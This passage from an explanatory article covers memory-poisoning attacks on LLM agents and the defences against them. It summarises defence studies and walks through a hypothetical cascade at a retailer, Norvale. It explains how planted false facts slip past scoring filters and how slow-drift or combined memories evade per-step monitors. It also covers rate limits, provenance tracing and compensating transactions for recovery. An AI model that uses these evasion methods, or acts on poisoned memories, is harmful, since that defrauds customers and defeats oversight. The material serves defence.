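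*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) combined trust scores with this kind of decay in agents that used clinical records. The result depended heavily on the threshold. A strict one blocked every entry, and a loose one missed subtle attacks.

### The trade-off in AM-Sentry

Torres and colleagues measured both the protection and the cost of their own defence, AM-Sentry. A policy decides what the agent may save, and an optional screen checks each memory again when the agent retrieves it. The policy has three levels. The loosest asks a model whether the memory would be useful. The middle one asks the model for four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

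U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t × (1 − o)

Here u is how useful the memory would be, r is how reliable it seems, o is how trustworthy its origin is, and t is its type, from 0 for a plain fact to 1 for an instruction. The agent saves the memory if the usefulness score U is above 0.4 and the vulnerability score V is below 0.6.

Under these formulas, the vulnerability score V can never reject a false fact or a false address, which are what GhostWriter plants. A plain fact has t = 0, so V is zero whoever sent it. Contact details have t = 0.1, so V can't exceed 0.1. Only U can reject these claims, and a claim from an unreliable source still passes if it looks essential (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6), so the remark about the loyalty scheme could easily get in.

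The strictest level uses a model to score each memory against a seven-item checklist. It rejects a memory outright if the model rates it as potentially harmful, and otherwise combines the remaining scores. A second model then checks for signs that an injection has manipulated the first.

Without a defence, about 98% of the poisoned messages reached memory. The middle level of defence still let in at least 70% with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, and with DeepSeek it was little or no better than the loosest level. The strictest level let in 15% on average with those three models, but 77% with the small Llama model, which struggled with the checklist.

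Adding the retrieval screen to the strictest level cut the success rate of complete attacks, in which the agent's behaviour changed, to below 12% for every model except Llama, where it was 20%. The average without defences was about 60%.

With most models, the defence lowered the A-Mem agent's score for correct answers by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test included changed deadlines and contact details, so a defence that rejected every change would have done badly. The drop was larger with Llama because it blocked many legitimate memories. The test covered only one simulated week in an office, and the drop might also be larger at a help desk with thousands of customers. The defence also needs at least one extra model call for every message.

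Torres and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers did not know about AM-Sentry. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that this matters a great deal. An attacker who knew the checklist could write a message to satisfy it.

Checks made when a memory is saved can also miss records that look harmless alone but do damage when the agent retrieves them together or when a trigger appears, as Gao and colleagues (2026) show in a second paper titled *MemPoison*. For example, one note might record that some phone numbers are out of date, and another that staff checked certain customers in person. Together, they give the agent a reason to skip the code. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen checks memories one at a time, so it might miss the combination too.

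An agent can better withstand a poisoned memory if it checks an authoritative record. For a Stanford course project, *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that learned to plant false memories. The agent later retrieved them, but it often looked up the true value with a tool and gave that instead. This defense works only where a separate record exists and the attacker can't edit it.

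### Watching the whole sequence

A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. In an article republished by Stuff, the Regina researcher reports that slow drift and backdoor triggers could escape checks on individual steps until the harm appeared in later interactions.

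Some attacks looked worse at one stage and better at the next before they succeeded, so staff who close an alert because the agent has gone back to normal could be closing it too early. The article supports this general warning but gives no detection rates, so a company can't use it to estimate how many attacks its own checks would miss.

Factories have long used a running total, called CUSUM, to notice slow changes that no single measurement reveals. Applied to an agent, it might be

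Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is the suspicion score of step t and k is an allowance slightly above the normal score. Suppose normal steps score 0.1, the attacker's steps score 0.2 and k is 0.15. A filter that blocks anything above 0.5 never reacts. The running total rises by 0.05 a step and reaches 1 after 20 steps, where it could raise an alarm. But if the attacker then behaves normally for 20 steps before the alarm level, or nobody acts on the alarm, the total falls back to zero. A trigger that lies unused for weeks adds nothing to it until the day it works.

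*Remembering More, Risking More* tested eight memory designs in three office-assistant scenarios and found that the same agent, with the same data, became safer or less safe as its memory filled. A security test at launch is therefore weak evidence of how safe the agent will be six months later. The study also found that the risk could be detected from what the agent had retrieved, before it answered, so a company could check at that point and hold back the action.

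Another approach is to check the order of the agent's actions instead of the text. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that attacks which used a poisoned memory to send data out by email had to call the memory tool before the email tool. An attacker can't avoid that order by rewording the text. However, the method requires the agent to fetch memories through a visible tool call, whereas Hermes loads its memory when a session starts. Legitimate emails would also follow the same order in an assistant that routinely looks up addresses in its memory.

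Detecting, containing and undoing a cascade all depend on logs. A useful log records which memories the agent retrieved in each case, what it wrote afterwards, and which agent asked for each change. Companies also need to keep these logs longer than a patient attacker is likely to wait.

### Stopping the spread

**Rate limits** restrict how often an agent may do something. A limit on all refunds would be too loose for Norvale because it would have to allow the 60 the company normally pays each day. A limit on gift cards sent to an address changed within the past day could be much tighter. If Norvale allowed three a day, the loss would fall from $3,600 to $600, and the fourth request on the first day would alert somebody. But a thief who took two a day would stay under the limit.

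**Automatic stops** switch off an action when a measure passes a set limit, such as ten failed identity checks in an hour. They act within seconds, but they can cause harm themselves. In OWASP's example of a cascade, defensive agents shut down a company's network over a false alert, and an attacker might trigger a stop on purpose. It is safer to stop one risky action than the whole system. Norvale could hold gift cards going to new addresses and still answer delivery questions.

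**Revoking stolen credentials** cuts off the thief's access, but it can take time. Some systems check a token's signature without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. Staff also have to look for accounts and roles that the thief created, as the attacker in the nx case did. Revocation does not remove a poisoned memory. If Norvale gave its support agent a new key, the agent would log in again and retrieve the same false note.

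Before deleting anything, staff should stop the agents from writing to memory and save a copy of what the memory contains. Otherwise, the agents may keep reproducing the false claim during the cleanup, and investigators may lose the evidence of where it came from.

### Tracing and reversing the damage

By the time somebody finds the false note, Norvale has written new notes based on it, changed addresses, recorded false check dates and paid out money. Deleting the original note corrects none of this, and the support agent could keep relying on the false claim because some of the new notes repeat it.

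Provenance records make a search possible. Staff can treat every record as a point and draw an arrow from record a to record b whenever an agent used a to write b. The records to check are all those they can reach from the false note m by following arrows:

D(m) = {b : there is a path from m to b}

At Norvale, arrows lead from the note to the request for a new address, then to the changed account, the check date and the gift card. Arrows also lead from the note to the summary of the second case, and from there to later cases that used the summary. Staff should also follow the arrows backwards from the note to the customer's original remark. Otherwise, the agent may reread the case containing that remark and save the same claim again.

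Some of the records the search finds will be correct, because an agent may have retrieved the note without relying on it. The search will miss any record for which nobody logged what the agent had read, and it can't reach records outside the company. If a customer's own agent has saved a false detail from Norvale, Norvale can only ask the customer to correct it.

Restoring the whole memory from a backup is simpler, but it discards everything the agent has learned since. At Norvale, restoring a month-old backup would discard notes from up to 12,000 cases. Staff could then have the agent process the genuine cases again, but this costs money, and the agent may write different notes the second time.

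Database engineers use *compensating transactions* to undo work that other systems have already accepted. Each transaction adds a new entry that cancels an earlier one, so the history stays intact.

| What the agents did | How Norvale reverses it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the email address | Restores the old address from the change log and logs everyone out | The impostor has seen the owner's orders and home address |
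| Entered a new date for the identity check | Restores the previous date | Other decisions that relied on the false date |
| Sent a gift card | Cancels the card | Anything the impostor has already bought |
| Marked the customer as verified | Adds a correction to the case | Summaries that other agents made from it |

The order of recovery matters because if Norvale sends out password resets before it restores the addresses, the links go to the impostors. Norvale also needs to correct the check dates before it restarts the billing agent. Otherwise, the agent will issue another gift card to an impostor who reports another damaged chair.

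Norvale could avoid some of this work by making payments easier to reverse. After a change of address, it could hold any gift card for a day and notify the old address and the phone number on the account. The real owner of a stolen account would then have a day to object while Norvale could still cancel the card at no cost. Honest customers who had lost access to their email would also wait a day for their money.
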